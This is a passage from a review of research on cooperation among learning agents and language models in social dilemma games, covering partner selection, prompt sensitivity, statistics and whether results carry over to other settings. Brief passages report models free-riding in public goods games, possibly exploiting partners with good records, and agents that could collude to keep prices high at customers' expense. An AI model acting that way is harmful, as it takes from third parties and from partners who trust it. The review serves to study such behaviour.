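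Leung and colleagues then changed the learning method so that both members of a pair, not just the one that chose, learned whether the other was worth choosing. This raised mutual cooperation to more than 40%. When one randomly drawn agent also witnessed each game, mutual cooperation eventually exceeded 90%. The rise from about 40% is therefore the fairest estimate of what witnesses add, since the change in learning method accounts for the earlier increase.

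Agents can also cooperate without choosing a specific partner. In an earlier experiment, *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024), agents could leave their current partner only for a random new one. They knew the new partner's last move, and mostly learned to play tit-for-tat and leave defectors. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removed that information, so new partners knew nothing about each other.

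In one partner-selection experiment, 20 agents learned to defect in the first round with a new partner, then stay and mostly cooperate. When they were paired at random and could not choose to leave, they learned to defect. Defecting in the first round discourages agents from exploiting one partner after another. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that exploited a new partner every round would earn 5 points a round if new partners cooperated immediately. If both partners defect in the first round, the agent cannot exploit anyone until the second. It then alternates between 1 and 5 points, an average of 3, which is no more than it would earn from steady cooperation.

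According to Russell and colleagues, agents stay with a partner that has just defected because any new partner would also defect in the first round. This is a simpler explanation than forgiveness or loyalty. The population's cooperation rate is also hard to interpret here, because it depends partly on how long pairs stay together. A pair that defects once and then always cooperates has a rate of 50% after two rounds and 95% after twenty.

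### Why differences between agents matter

All these results come from simulations, which can't show whether cooperation would emerge under other conditions. A mathematical analysis from May 2026, *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, identifies one general requirement: even if agents in its model can leave defectors, they can't learn to cooperate unless their chances of cooperating differ.

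Each agent in the model has a single probability of cooperating, and adjusts it towards whichever move has brought more reward. It can't respond to its partner's moves. Suppose that the Out-for-Tat rule keeps only mutual cooperators together and the payoffs are b + c, b, c and 0. If agents play two rounds before each update, the average advantage of cooperating is

b × variance − 2c,

where the variance measures how much the agents' probabilities of cooperating differ. The second term is the cost of cooperating, which is c in each round. The first is the benefit of cooperating in round one, because it gives the agent a chance to keep a good partner. If everyone has the same probability of cooperating, a new partner is no worse than the old one and this benefit disappears.

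Two populations with the same cooperation rate can therefore develop in opposite directions. Suppose b is 3, c is 0.1 and the cooperation rate is 50%. If half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, the variance is 0.25 and cooperating has an advantage of 0.55 points. If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is 0 and cooperating has a disadvantage of 0.2 points.

Variation is necessary but may not be enough. The variance of a set of probabilities can't exceed 0.25, so in the two-round version b must exceed 8c. The paper mentions a weaker condition, b > 4c. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, b is only 2c, so cooperation can never be advantageous on average in two rounds, though more rounds relax this limit.

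Chance also mattered in the model's simulations. With the payoffs from the example above and a starting variance of 0.05, a cooperative group emerged even though cooperation began at a disadvantage of 0.05 points. The formula describes average changes, but each agent learns from its own games, so luck can make agents more different from one another. In another simulation, every agent started with a probability of 50%, and a cooperative group formed only when the learning rate was high enough for chance to create these differences.

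The proof applies to agents that can't retaliate. The agents studied by Anastassacos and colleagues could learn TFT, so the proof doesn't show that they needed the same variation. The model also imposes the rule for staying or leaving, which agents in *Defection at First Sight* had to learn. Reverse Out-for-Tat keeps a pair together only if both defect, so it never keeps cooperators together. It still gives cooperation exactly the same advantage over two rounds, because it leaves defectors stuck with each other.

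Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, study players that imitate more successful neighbours. The strength of each tie is the average of the two players' cooperation levels, so players don't choose their partners. Without noise, all players end up with the same strategy, but in their example this strategy is more cooperative than the one reached on a network with equal, fixed ties. Stronger ties among cooperators can thus help cooperation even without deliberate partner choice.

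### Choices and motives

Agents may also make the same choices using different information. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) considers agents that choose partners by visible attributes and others that take past behaviour into account. If most cooperators shared a visible attribute, both kinds of agent might choose the same partners, and those relying on appearance would seem to be rewarding cooperation. Researchers could tell the two kinds apart by giving the attribute to defectors instead and checking whether the choices changed.

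Motives are at least as hard to infer for language models. The models in *CoopEval* could see their partners' actions in earlier games but couldn't choose their partners. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. They may have distrusted a good record, or seen it as a chance to exploit the partner. Their explanations often mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies (58%) and never mentioned reciprocity, but may not reflect what caused their decisions.

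Even if these models had been free to choose their partners, a preference for those with good records wouldn't have settled the question, because a model looking for someone to exploit would have the same preference. The model's next move is more informative. A model that chooses a cooperator and then defects is exploiting that partner, whatever reason it gives. If it cooperates, it may be doing so only because others can see its moves or refuse to play with it. Researchers could test this by hiding its moves from future partners, or removing their right to refuse, and checking whether it still cooperates.

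## How reliable are the numbers?

Most of the language model experiments described so far used a single wording for each prompt, so the cooperation rates they measured could depend on details they weren't meant to test, such as whether the instructions form a paragraph or a list. Researchers can check for this by repeating a study with only such details changed and seeing whether the result stays the same.

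### The same instructions in three formats

In May 2026, four researchers at the University of Southern California argued for making such checks routine. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had GPT-5.2 play 10-round matches with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and ran 30 simulations of each condition. They repeated the experiments with three other models. Each model played against four fixed opponents (ALLC, ALLD, TFT and a random player) and against a twin, a copy of itself with the same prompt. The researchers changed one part of the prompt at a time:

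- the format of the persona, which describes the character the model should play, as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table
- the framing of the game, in standard terms, in moral terms (to "cooperate fairly" or to "exploit") or in terms of risk
- the format of the match history, as a table or in sentences, with or without summary statistics.

The same team published a more detailed analysis in October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The table shows its results for twins. Each cell gives the largest difference in cooperation rate between any two versions, in percentage points, followed by the largest difference in points per round.

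| Model | Format of the persona | Framing of the game | Format of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 (1.48) | 19.3 (0.42) | 6.2 (0.10) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 (1.49) | 3.3 (0.09) | 2.7 (0.05) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 (0.79) | 9.0 (0.19) | 13.8 (0.29) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 (0.14) | 8.8 (0.15) | 1.0 (0.01) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated with its twin in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written as a paragraph, 97.0% when it was a table, and only 23.0% when it was a list. Each player also averaged 1.48 fewer points a round with the list than with the paragraph. This payoff gap adds little information beyond the cooperation rates, because a drop of 75.2 percentage points in cooperation lowers the average payoff by 1.50 points if the share of one-sided rounds stays the same.

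The personas differ in wording as well as format. All three instruct the model to maximise its long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. But "staying competitive" appears only at the end of a sentence in the paragraph, while it is a separate instruction in the list and the table. Gemini cooperated about 36 points less when given the list or the table than when given the paragraph, so the wording may explain its result. The wording can't explain GPT-5.2's result, because the table contains the same instruction as the list and hardly changed that model's behaviour.

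Framing had an even larger effect on some older models. *Same Game, Different Story*, a benchmark from July 2026, estimates from the charts in an earlier article that GPT-4 cooperated in either 0% or 98.7% of trials of the same prisoner's dilemma, depending on which of two stories framed it. In a game where cooperating always gives a higher payoff, GPT-4 cooperated every time with both stories.

### Fixed opponents and twins

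The effect of a prompt change also depends on the opponent. The next table compares the paragraph persona with the other two. For fixed opponents, it gives the average size of the four differences, ignoring their direction.

| Comparison | Opponent | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph and list | Fixed | 27.1 | 31.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| Paragraph and list | Twin | 75.2 | 77.7 | 35.7 | 1.3 |
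| Paragraph and table | Fixed | 58.9 | 42.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Paragraph and table | Twin | 1.2 | 14.3 | 36.0 | 7.7 |

When a model plays its twin, a new prompt changes both players at once, and each then reacts to the other, so a small difference can grow or disappear. Testing GPT-5.2 only against its twin would suggest that the paragraph and table prompts are interchangeable, although they differ by 59 points against fixed opponents. The May paper's abstract contrasts GPT-5.2 with a model that shifted by only 1 point. That model is DeepSeek, and the figure holds only between the paragraph and list prompts when it plays its twin.

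Differences between the prompts for the two settings may account for some of this. Against ALLC, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph. This is the largest difference possible, so the model must have cooperated in every round with the paragraph and defected in every round with the table, including the first, before it had seen any of its opponent's moves. Yet with a twin, the table persona cooperated 97% of the time, and a player that opens every 10-round match with a defection can't exceed 90%. Unless the model's behaviour changed between the two papers, something other than the opponent's play must have differed.

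A similar problem affects the framing results. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 19.3 points higher with the moral framing than with the standard one, so its rate with the standard framing was at most 80.7%. The framing comparison used the paragraph persona, which produced a 98.2% cooperation rate in the persona experiment. Either the persona experiment described the game differently, or the same prompt gave different results on different occasions.

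The two papers also reach opposite conclusions about which setting matters in a second simulation, where 100 agents with fixed opinions interact on a social network. In May, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five strengthened their tendency to interact with others of the same opinion (from 0.247 to 0.277 on the assortment coefficient), while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, the number of posts shown made almost no difference (0.001) and activity had a clear effect (0.068). Other details of the simulation may have changed in between, but both papers came from the same team and used the same model and 30 runs per condition.

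### The proposed audit

Ye and colleagues want researchers to make claims only as strong as their checks allow. They list 13 kinds of choice that could affect a simulation. Eight concern its design, such as the model, the memory and the rules of interaction. The other five concern the way researchers present the same design to the model, such as its format, wording and order. An "audit card" then takes researchers through five steps:

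1. State the claim and what would have to stay the same for it to hold.
2. For each possible change, decide whether it is relevant to the claim or a mere detail of implementation.
3. Before seeing any results, fix the changes to test, the number of runs and the tolerance.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect.
5. Classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

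They classify the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably as sensitive to implementation, because the persona's format should be irrelevant to that claim. They consider framing relevant, so the 19-point difference limits the claim's scope instead of refuting it. These classifications depend on the claim, so a company that always writes its personas as lists could reasonably claim that its own agents rarely cooperate.

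No outside reply to the paper seems to have appeared by early October 2026, but the researchers answer three objections themselves. One is that every empirical method is sensitive to such choices. They agree, and say this is why other fields have developed standard checks. Another is that language models aren't people, so simulations should only suggest hypotheses about human behaviour. They respond that researchers already use simulations to evaluate policies. This objection matters less for tournaments meant to evaluate the models themselves.

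The most practical objection is that the checks take too many resources. The researchers suggest that exploratory work needs fewer checks, and that other studies should begin with the choices most likely to affect their claims. That advice is hard to follow, because they also argue that nobody can tell which choices matter without testing them. For example, they say a claim about stable cooperation requires checks of persona and framing more than of the match history. But for Gemini, the largest difference from changing the history's format was bigger than the largest from changing the framing.

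### Does the model recognise the game?

Language models are trained on many texts about the prisoner's dilemma. A model that recognises the game may draw on the result that defection is the dominant choice, the argument that cooperation unravels when both players know the last round, or Axelrod's advice not to defect first but to retaliate. These lead to different moves, and a small change in the prompt might affect which one the model uses. Its cooperation rate would then partly measure what it learned about game theory in training, and might not apply to a situation that has the same incentives but that the model doesn't recognise as a prisoner's dilemma.

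Researchers often try to prevent this by hiding the game's name. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, the five open models chose between "Blue" (cooperate) and "Yellow" (defect) in a "repeated two-option game". The prompt also told them they were human decision-makers with a limited ability to compute optimal strategies.

Hiding the name didn't make the models behave like people. People cooperated much less when their partners were shuffled. Among the models, Gemma's cooperation fell the most, from 93% to 88%, while Llama and Phi cooperated more. However, the shuffled condition for models only partly resembled the human one. The models were told that their opponent would change every round, but they actually played against an agent without memory, and their prompts no longer included the history with their opponent.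 Any of these differences could have affected their choices.

The experiment can't show whether the colours prevented recognition, because no condition named the game. A model might still recognise it from the payoffs alone, or from the prompt's mention of a "mixed strategy", a term from game theory. The colours also make Qwen's cooperation rate of 100% ambiguous. Blue, the cooperative action, always came first in the list, so Qwen could have been cooperating or just picking the first option. Swapping the colours in half of the runs would distinguish these explanations.

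The framing experiment by Ye and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of recognizing the game either, because the two framings that don't name the prisoner's dilemma also describe the moves differently. A cleaner test would use the same text with and without the name. Researchers could also name the prisoner's dilemma but change the payoffs so that cooperating always earns more. A model that still defected would probably be relying on what it memorized about the game.

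### Does competition between groups increase cooperation?

A change to the tournament can also change the prompt unintentionally. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, August 2025) tested a theory that, among people, repeated interaction and rivalry between groups produce more cooperation together than either does alone. Each tournament had six agents, all running on the same model. The agents chose between moves called "action a" and "action b", and could leave a match early. In one version, everyone played everyone without teams. In another, agents were split into two teams of three and played only against the other team. The combined version had the same teams, but agents also played their teammates.

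| Model | No teams | Opposing team only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The cooperation rates fit the theory for Qwen3 and Phi-4 but not for Cogito, which cooperated most when it played only the opposing team. Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito understood the game less well, because it did worse on questions about the rules and its opponents' behaviour.

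The goal in the prompt changed along with the tournament structure, so these differences can't be attributed to the structure alone. The goal was the highest personal score when there were no teams, the highest group score when agents played only the opposing team, and both in the combined version. Including other players' points in an agent's goal might by itself make the agent cooperate more. Running each structure with each goal would separate the two effects.

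The averages also cover different matches. In the combined version, 6 of the 15 matches are between teammates. If all matches were equally long and Phi-4 still cooperated with the other team 13% of the time, cooperating with teammates 88% of the time would be enough to raise its average to 43%. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to matches within teams.

First-round moves are better evidence that the agents became more cooperative in general, because the prompt hid the new opponent's identity and team until the second round. Qwen3 opened with cooperation in 39% of matches in the combined version, compared with 27% without teams and 26% against the opposing team only. For Phi-4, the figures were 43%, 29% and 29%. But the agents knew they might be facing a teammate, and their goals still differed.

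### What counts as one observation?

The uncertainty of these figures depends on how many independent observations they are based on. Tonini and Galke ran each version five times per model. For Qwen3 without teams, this produced 75 matches and 150 first moves, and they report a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 34%, which is exactly the interval for 150 independent moves. But every agent made plans based on its earlier matches, so one match could affect the next, and only the five tournaments were independent of one another.

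Agents in the same population are not independent observations, because they react to one another. A single defection can provoke retaliation for the rest of a match, and in an evolving population it can also change which types of agent spread. Agents that run on the same model also share its tendencies. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of guidelines for simulated societies, warns that such agents may converge on a consensus that reflects the model's bias unless researchers deliberately make them different.

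Ye and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating each simulation run as one observation. Their 95% interval for GPT-5.2's drop of 75.2 points runs from 62.0 to 88.3, or about 13 points either side. If the 600 moves in each condition had been independent, the interval would have been only about 3.5 points either side. The 600 moves therefore gave less precision than 50 independent moves would have.

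By the same standard, the study with coloured moves has only one observation per model and condition, so we can't tell from its rates how different they would have been in another game.

### More runs or more strategies

Simulations of written strategies raise a further problem. If a type takes over in a share p of n independent runs, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error for a share near 50% is 2.2 percentage points with 500 runs and 5 points with 100. Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations used 500 runs per condition, but all the runs for a given model and prompt drew on the same 75 written strategies. The standard error therefore indicates only how closely another 500 runs with those strategies would agree. More runs wouldn't show how a new set of 75 strategies from the same model would perform.

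To find out how reliable the results are, researchers need a nested design, in which the model writes several sets of strategies and each set goes through several runs. The share of runs in which aggressive agents take over is then calculated for each set and counts as one observation. Suppose there are five sets with 100 runs each, and the takeover shares are 38%, 61%, 47%, 55% and 49%. The average is 50%. The standard deviation across the sets is 8.7 points, so the standard error is 8.7/√5, or 3.9 points. With only five sets, the 95% confidence interval is about 11 points either side of the average. Wrongly treating all 500 runs as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval of about 4 points either side.

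With m sets and n runs per set, the variance of the average is

(variance between sets)/m + (variance between runs)/(mn).

The next table assumes that the true takeover share varies between sets with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each run either ends in a takeover or doesn't, so the standard deviation between runs is about 50 points.

| Sets | Runs per set | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
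|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 3.2 |

Twenty sets with 25 runs each give as precise an estimate as ten sets with 500 runs each. New sets take more work than new runs, because the model has to write and code more strategies. An easier approximation is to form new sets of the same size by drawing strategies at random, with replacement, from the existing ones. This estimates how much sets would vary, provided the model wrote its strategies independently.

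To compare play with and without noise, researchers can run both conditions on the same sets and calculate the difference within each set, which removes much of the variation between sets. To support a claim about a model beyond a single prompt, they also need to test several prompts, with several sets for each. The persona experiment suggests that results could vary more between prompts than between sets.

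### Many comparisons

Researchers who compare many models, prompts and conditions will find some differences by chance. If there are no real effects, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one result that is significant at the 5% level. The experiments with twins allow 12 comparisons per model (three between personas, three between framings and six between history formats), or 96 across four models and two outcomes. If persona, framing and history format had no effect, about five of the 96 would still be significant.

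Ye and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons in May. In October, they used Holm's method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three comparisons, the smallest must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the last at most 0.05, and the procedure stops at the first p-value above its limit. If the p-values are 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first comparison counts as significant, although all three are below 0.05. They applied the method separately to each model, outcome and part of the prompt, making 24 groups, so about one group could still contain a false result by chance.

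The 75-point shift would remain significant after any reasonable correction. For smaller differences, significance is a poor guide to importance. DeepSeek's 1.3-point difference between the paragraph and the list was significant, while Gemini's 13.8-point difference between history formats was not, because its runs varied more. The lack of significance doesn't show that Gemini is insensitive to the format, but chance has probably exaggerated the difference, since it is the largest of six.

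### What a report needs to state

Readers can check a result only if the researchers publish enough detail to repeat the experiment or recalculate its measures.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Models from the same company can behave differently, and settings such as temperature control how random their answers are. |
| Full prompts | The goal, the persona's format and the presentation of the history can all change cooperation. |
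| Payoffs as the players saw them | Tonini and Galke's paper lists −1 for an exploited player and 0 for mutual defection, but the prompt gives 0 and 1. |
| δ or the fixed match length, and what players knew about it | These determine whether the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation. |
| Noise, and the treatment of unreadable replies | Ye and colleagues count a reply as a defection if it is still unreadable after one retry, so a confusing prompt could look like a selfish model. |
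| Population composition | Takeover rates and partner choices mean little without the rates expected by chance. |
| Seeds, and the number of runs, strategy sets and prompts | Readers need to know which of these the standard error covers. |
| Full payoff table, including each type against itself | Others can then recalculate the result for a different population. |
| Selection matrix for each run, if agents choose partners | Averages over runs can hide lasting partnerships. |

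Seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, may not be enough to reproduce an experiment with a commercial model. The company may not let users control the model's own randomness, and it may later change or withdraw the model. Researchers can deal with this by logging every decision. For each round, Ye and colleagues record the full prompt, the raw reply, whether the program could read it, both players' moves and the payoffs. Others can use such a log to recalculate cooperation rates and count unreadable replies even after the model is no longer available.

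## Does cooperation in a tournament carry over to other settings?

A cooperation rate describes only how certain agents played one game with certain partners, even if the rate stays about the same when the prompt changes. It does not show that the same agents will cooperate with partners they have never met, cooperate in other tasks, or behave well in general, and each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

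### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn by playing only with one another may come to depend on habits that outsiders don't share. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests for this problem. Reinforcement learners first trained in 21 game worlds. In one, they harvested apples that stopped growing back if anyone picked a patch bare. The researchers then replaced some of the players with a "background population" of agents that the learners had never met.

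"Resident" tests check whether the learners, who are in the majority, keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In "visitor" tests, the learners are in the minority and have to fit in with other agents' conventions. A further test fills every position with copies of one agent, which exposes agents that rely on others to do part of the work.

Some of the learners trained on their own reward and others on the group's average reward. In two coordination games, two of the learning methods scored about the same with either reward when agents played their training partners. With strangers, the agents trained on the group's reward did worse and scored closer to random play. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. But in a game where agents had to clean a river so that berries would grow, only the agents trained on the group's reward learned to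 do clearly better than random.

Agents tested with strangers can still use other shortcuts. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), agents meet new partners in a world they already know, so a developer can tailor an agent to that world. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a contest in which 23 teams faced 51 unseen scenarios. The top entries tended to do best where the scenario didn't call for cooperative abilities, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at cooperating. According to the contest's organisers, the winner used hard-coded rules for particular worlds.

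### The Concordia contest

A similar contest for language-model agents took place at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the results. Agents wrote what they wanted to do in ordinary language, and a language model acting as "game master" decided what happened. There were five settings:

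- contestants on a reality show talk to each other and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma
- friends with different favourite pubs try to meet at the same one, although some pubs may be closed
- merchants haggle over the price of fruit
- workers decide whether to strike against a boss
- two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance.

All 25 teams had to build their agents on Gemma 2, a small Google language model with 9 billion parameters. They wrote the code around it, such as its memory and instructions, so the contest compared ways of using one model rather than different models.

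The organisers ran the final evaluation on 14 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen. They designed most of these so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding outcomes that also benefited others. They rescaled each agent's score so that 0 was the lowest possible in theory and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426. This isn't a cooperation rate, and the theoretical maximum may be impossible for any agent to reach. Comparing entries with the organisers' simple "rational agent" is more informative, and only five clearly beat it. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

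The five best entries then played one another and the rational agent. The entry that had ranked fourth came first under every ranking method. The original leader came last by Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, and fourth by three other methods. Its original rank had therefore depended partly on the organisers' background characters.

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues think these agents may have been overfitted to the development scenarios. They also acknowledge that Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce relevant text, so the low scores partly reflect a weak model. We don't yet know how agents built on current models would do.

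### Other tasks

A player in a two-player tournament faces one partner at a time, has the same options as that partner, sees exactly what the partner did and knows what every outcome is worth. A deployed agent may deal with many parties at once, and some may have more power than it does, as an employer has over its workers. It may have to negotiate before anyone knows what cooperating would involve. Other parties' actions can be ambiguous. For example, a low offer may come from greed or from an honest estimate of the goods' value. The agent may also be unsure what its own choices will earn.

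*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models across 38 games. Models that cooperated more also tended to trust more in games where one player sends money and hopes the other will return some. The bargaining results are harder to interpret. Affonso says that cooperative models don't demand less, because demands in matches between models range from 32% to 51% regardless of cooperation rate. But the paper also reports that Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative ones, demand 32% to 41%, while OpenAI's newest and least cooperative models demand more.

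### Contributing whatever the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that models can cooperate without responding to the reasons for cooperating. The study used a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left; otherwise, a disaster destroys all their savings with probability p.

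An equal split of the target costs each player 20 units and leaves 20. If nobody contributes, each player's expected payoff is 40(1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if

20 > 40(1 − p), or p > 1/2.

At a risk of 10%, contributing nothing is worth 36 units on average, compared with 20 for the equal split.

In the main experiment, six copies of the same model played together at 11 risk levels from 0 to 100%. The table shows the average number of units each player contributed over the whole game. The last two columns cover all risk levels.

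| Model | No risk | No risk, selfish goal stated | 10% and 90% risk | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 19.9 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 18.4 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 35.1 | 100% | 5.0 |

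Gemini and Grok reached the target in every game, but Grok's players kept only a quarter as much as Gemini's because they continued contributing long after the pool was full. Qwen's players usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so they missed the target despite contributing almost enough to reach it.

Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. Neither caution nor generosity can explain this, because there was no disaster to prevent and nobody gained from the pool. The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target, but replacing such phrases with neutral ones made little difference. Contributions at zero risk fell sharply only when the prompt also said that the player's own cash was all that mattered, and then only for three of these four models. Even with that prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at 10% risk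 (7.7 units) and a full share at 90% (20.1).

Huynh and colleagues point out that a very cautious player might reasonably contribute the same amount at every positive risk level. But when asked separately which strategy had the higher average payoff, three models mostly answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, while their contributions hardly did. A model's answers about a game are therefore a poor guide to how it will play.

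The models also struggled with partners unlike themselves. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When a Qwen agent replaced one of the six, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen tended to stop contributing in the last round and nobody had contributed anything extra. In another 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners. It played the best strategy in 186 of them, and in all 186 that strategy happened to be contributing exactly an equal share.

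These results come from five models and ten games per condition. The prompt didn't show the pool's running total, so some of the late contributions may be arithmetic errors. But such errors can't explain the contributions at zero risk, where the total made no difference.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models in a public goods game in early 2025. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common project. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven agents shared one project, an agent got back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, tokens for each token it contributed, so it earned more by keeping the token. But if everyone contributed everything, each agent would get back 32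 tokens.

Before contributing, agents chose between two groups. Members of only one group could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Punishing cost 1 token and took 3 from the target.

The four models without special training in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and almost never kept nearly all their tokens. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4, and its agents gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design averaged 18.3. They mostly enforced cooperation with punishments, whereas all the models preferred rewards.

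The data support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. If reasoning itself reduced cooperation, its contributions should have fallen. The reasoning models also differ from the others in ways besides reasoning, so their training may affect cooperation more than the extra reasoning does.

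Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, found no clear difference between reasoning and other variants among 41 open-weight models playing six games. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that all reasoning models free-ride just because some do.

### Do game scores predict real work?

No published study appears to have correlated language models' scores in the prisoner's dilemma with their behaviour in realistic tasks. Kumar and colleagues come closest, but their six games don't include the prisoner's dilemma. The same models then worked in teams of two or three agents with different roles, analysing data and writing scientific reports under a shared budget. Models that coordinated well in the games produced more accurate, better and more complete reports, and this association held after the researchers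 controlled for other factors, including general ability.

This is encouraging for the use of games in general, but it doesn't validate the prisoner's dilemma. One of the games that predicted performance is the weakest-link game, in which each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort in the group minus its own. If everyone else chooses 10, a player earns 10 by doing the same and 9 by choosing 9. Because a player gains nothing by choosing a lower effort than the others, the game mainly tests whether players expect high effort from one another. The prisoner's dilemma is different because a player always gains from defecting in the current round.

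The models did much worse in games where a player could gain at the group's expense. Play came close to the best outcome for the group 64% of the time in the weakest-link game, which lacks this temptation, but only 2.4% of the time in a public goods game and 0.5% in a game about sharing a common resource. A model that coordinates well on a scientific report may still take more than its share when it would benefit from doing so.

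### Cooperation against outsiders

Cooperation between players can harm people who aren't in the game. Suppose two sellers with no costs serve 100 customers, each of whom buys one item from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, the customers split evenly. Each seller can charge $3 or $2, with these profits for the seller in the row:

| | The other charges $3 | The other charges $2 |
|---|---|---|
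| Charge $3 | $150 | $0 |
| Charge $2 | $200 | $100 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price high. Two sellers that play tit-for-tat can sustain the high price whenever δ, the chance of another round, is at least 1/2. Together they then earn $300 a round instead of $200, and the extra $100 comes from their customers. A tournament would record 100% cooperation, perfect equality and the highest possible total payoff, because the customers aren't players and their losses don't count.

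Affonso cites pricing experiments in which Q-learning agents learned to collude without being programmed to. Language models might do the same, and a benchmark could reward them for it. In the traveler's dilemma, one of *CoopEval*'s games, two sellers score higher if neither undercuts the other. Southampton's programs in the 2004 tournament likewise cooperated with one another at the expense of all the other entries.

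Evaluators can look for this harm by measuring what happens to others. Leibo and colleagues recorded the background population's average reward and how equally its members shared it, and suggested that such measures might indicate how trained agents would affect people. In a market test, this would require including the customers in the simulation.

### Self-interest or concern for others

A player that cares only about its own points can still gain by cooperating in a repeated game, so cooperation there doesn't reveal a player's motive. To find out whether a player also cares about its partner, researchers can remove the selfish reasons for cooperating. They can make a round the last one, hide the player's moves from later partners, or give only one of the two players a choice so that the other can't retaliate.

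Evaluators could base a further test on the collective-risk game, because a player may cooperate out of habit. The table shows what each kind of player would do.

| What the researchers remove | Self-interested player | Player that cares about its partner | Player that cooperates by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future, observers and retaliation | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Any benefit to the partner as well | Stops | Stops | Continues |

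Affonso told the models that each match lasted ten rounds, so cooperating in the last round could not earn cooperation later in the match. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth, so its earlier cooperation looks strategic. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in almost all first rounds and 57% of last rounds. People in similar experiments typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds.

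Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that Claude may not apply backward induction to these decisions. Cooperating in the last round also benefits the partner, so the test can't distinguish concern for the partner from habit. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, contributed when the risk was zero, which makes habit a serious possibility. Repeating the last round with payoffs that make cooperation useless to both players would help distinguish the two explanations.

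Tonini and Galke define "one-shot cooperation" as cooperating with an unknown partner and no prospect of meeting again, but they measured it with the opening moves of matches that continued. The first round of a repeated match is a weaker test of this than the last, because players still have a selfish reason to cooperate.

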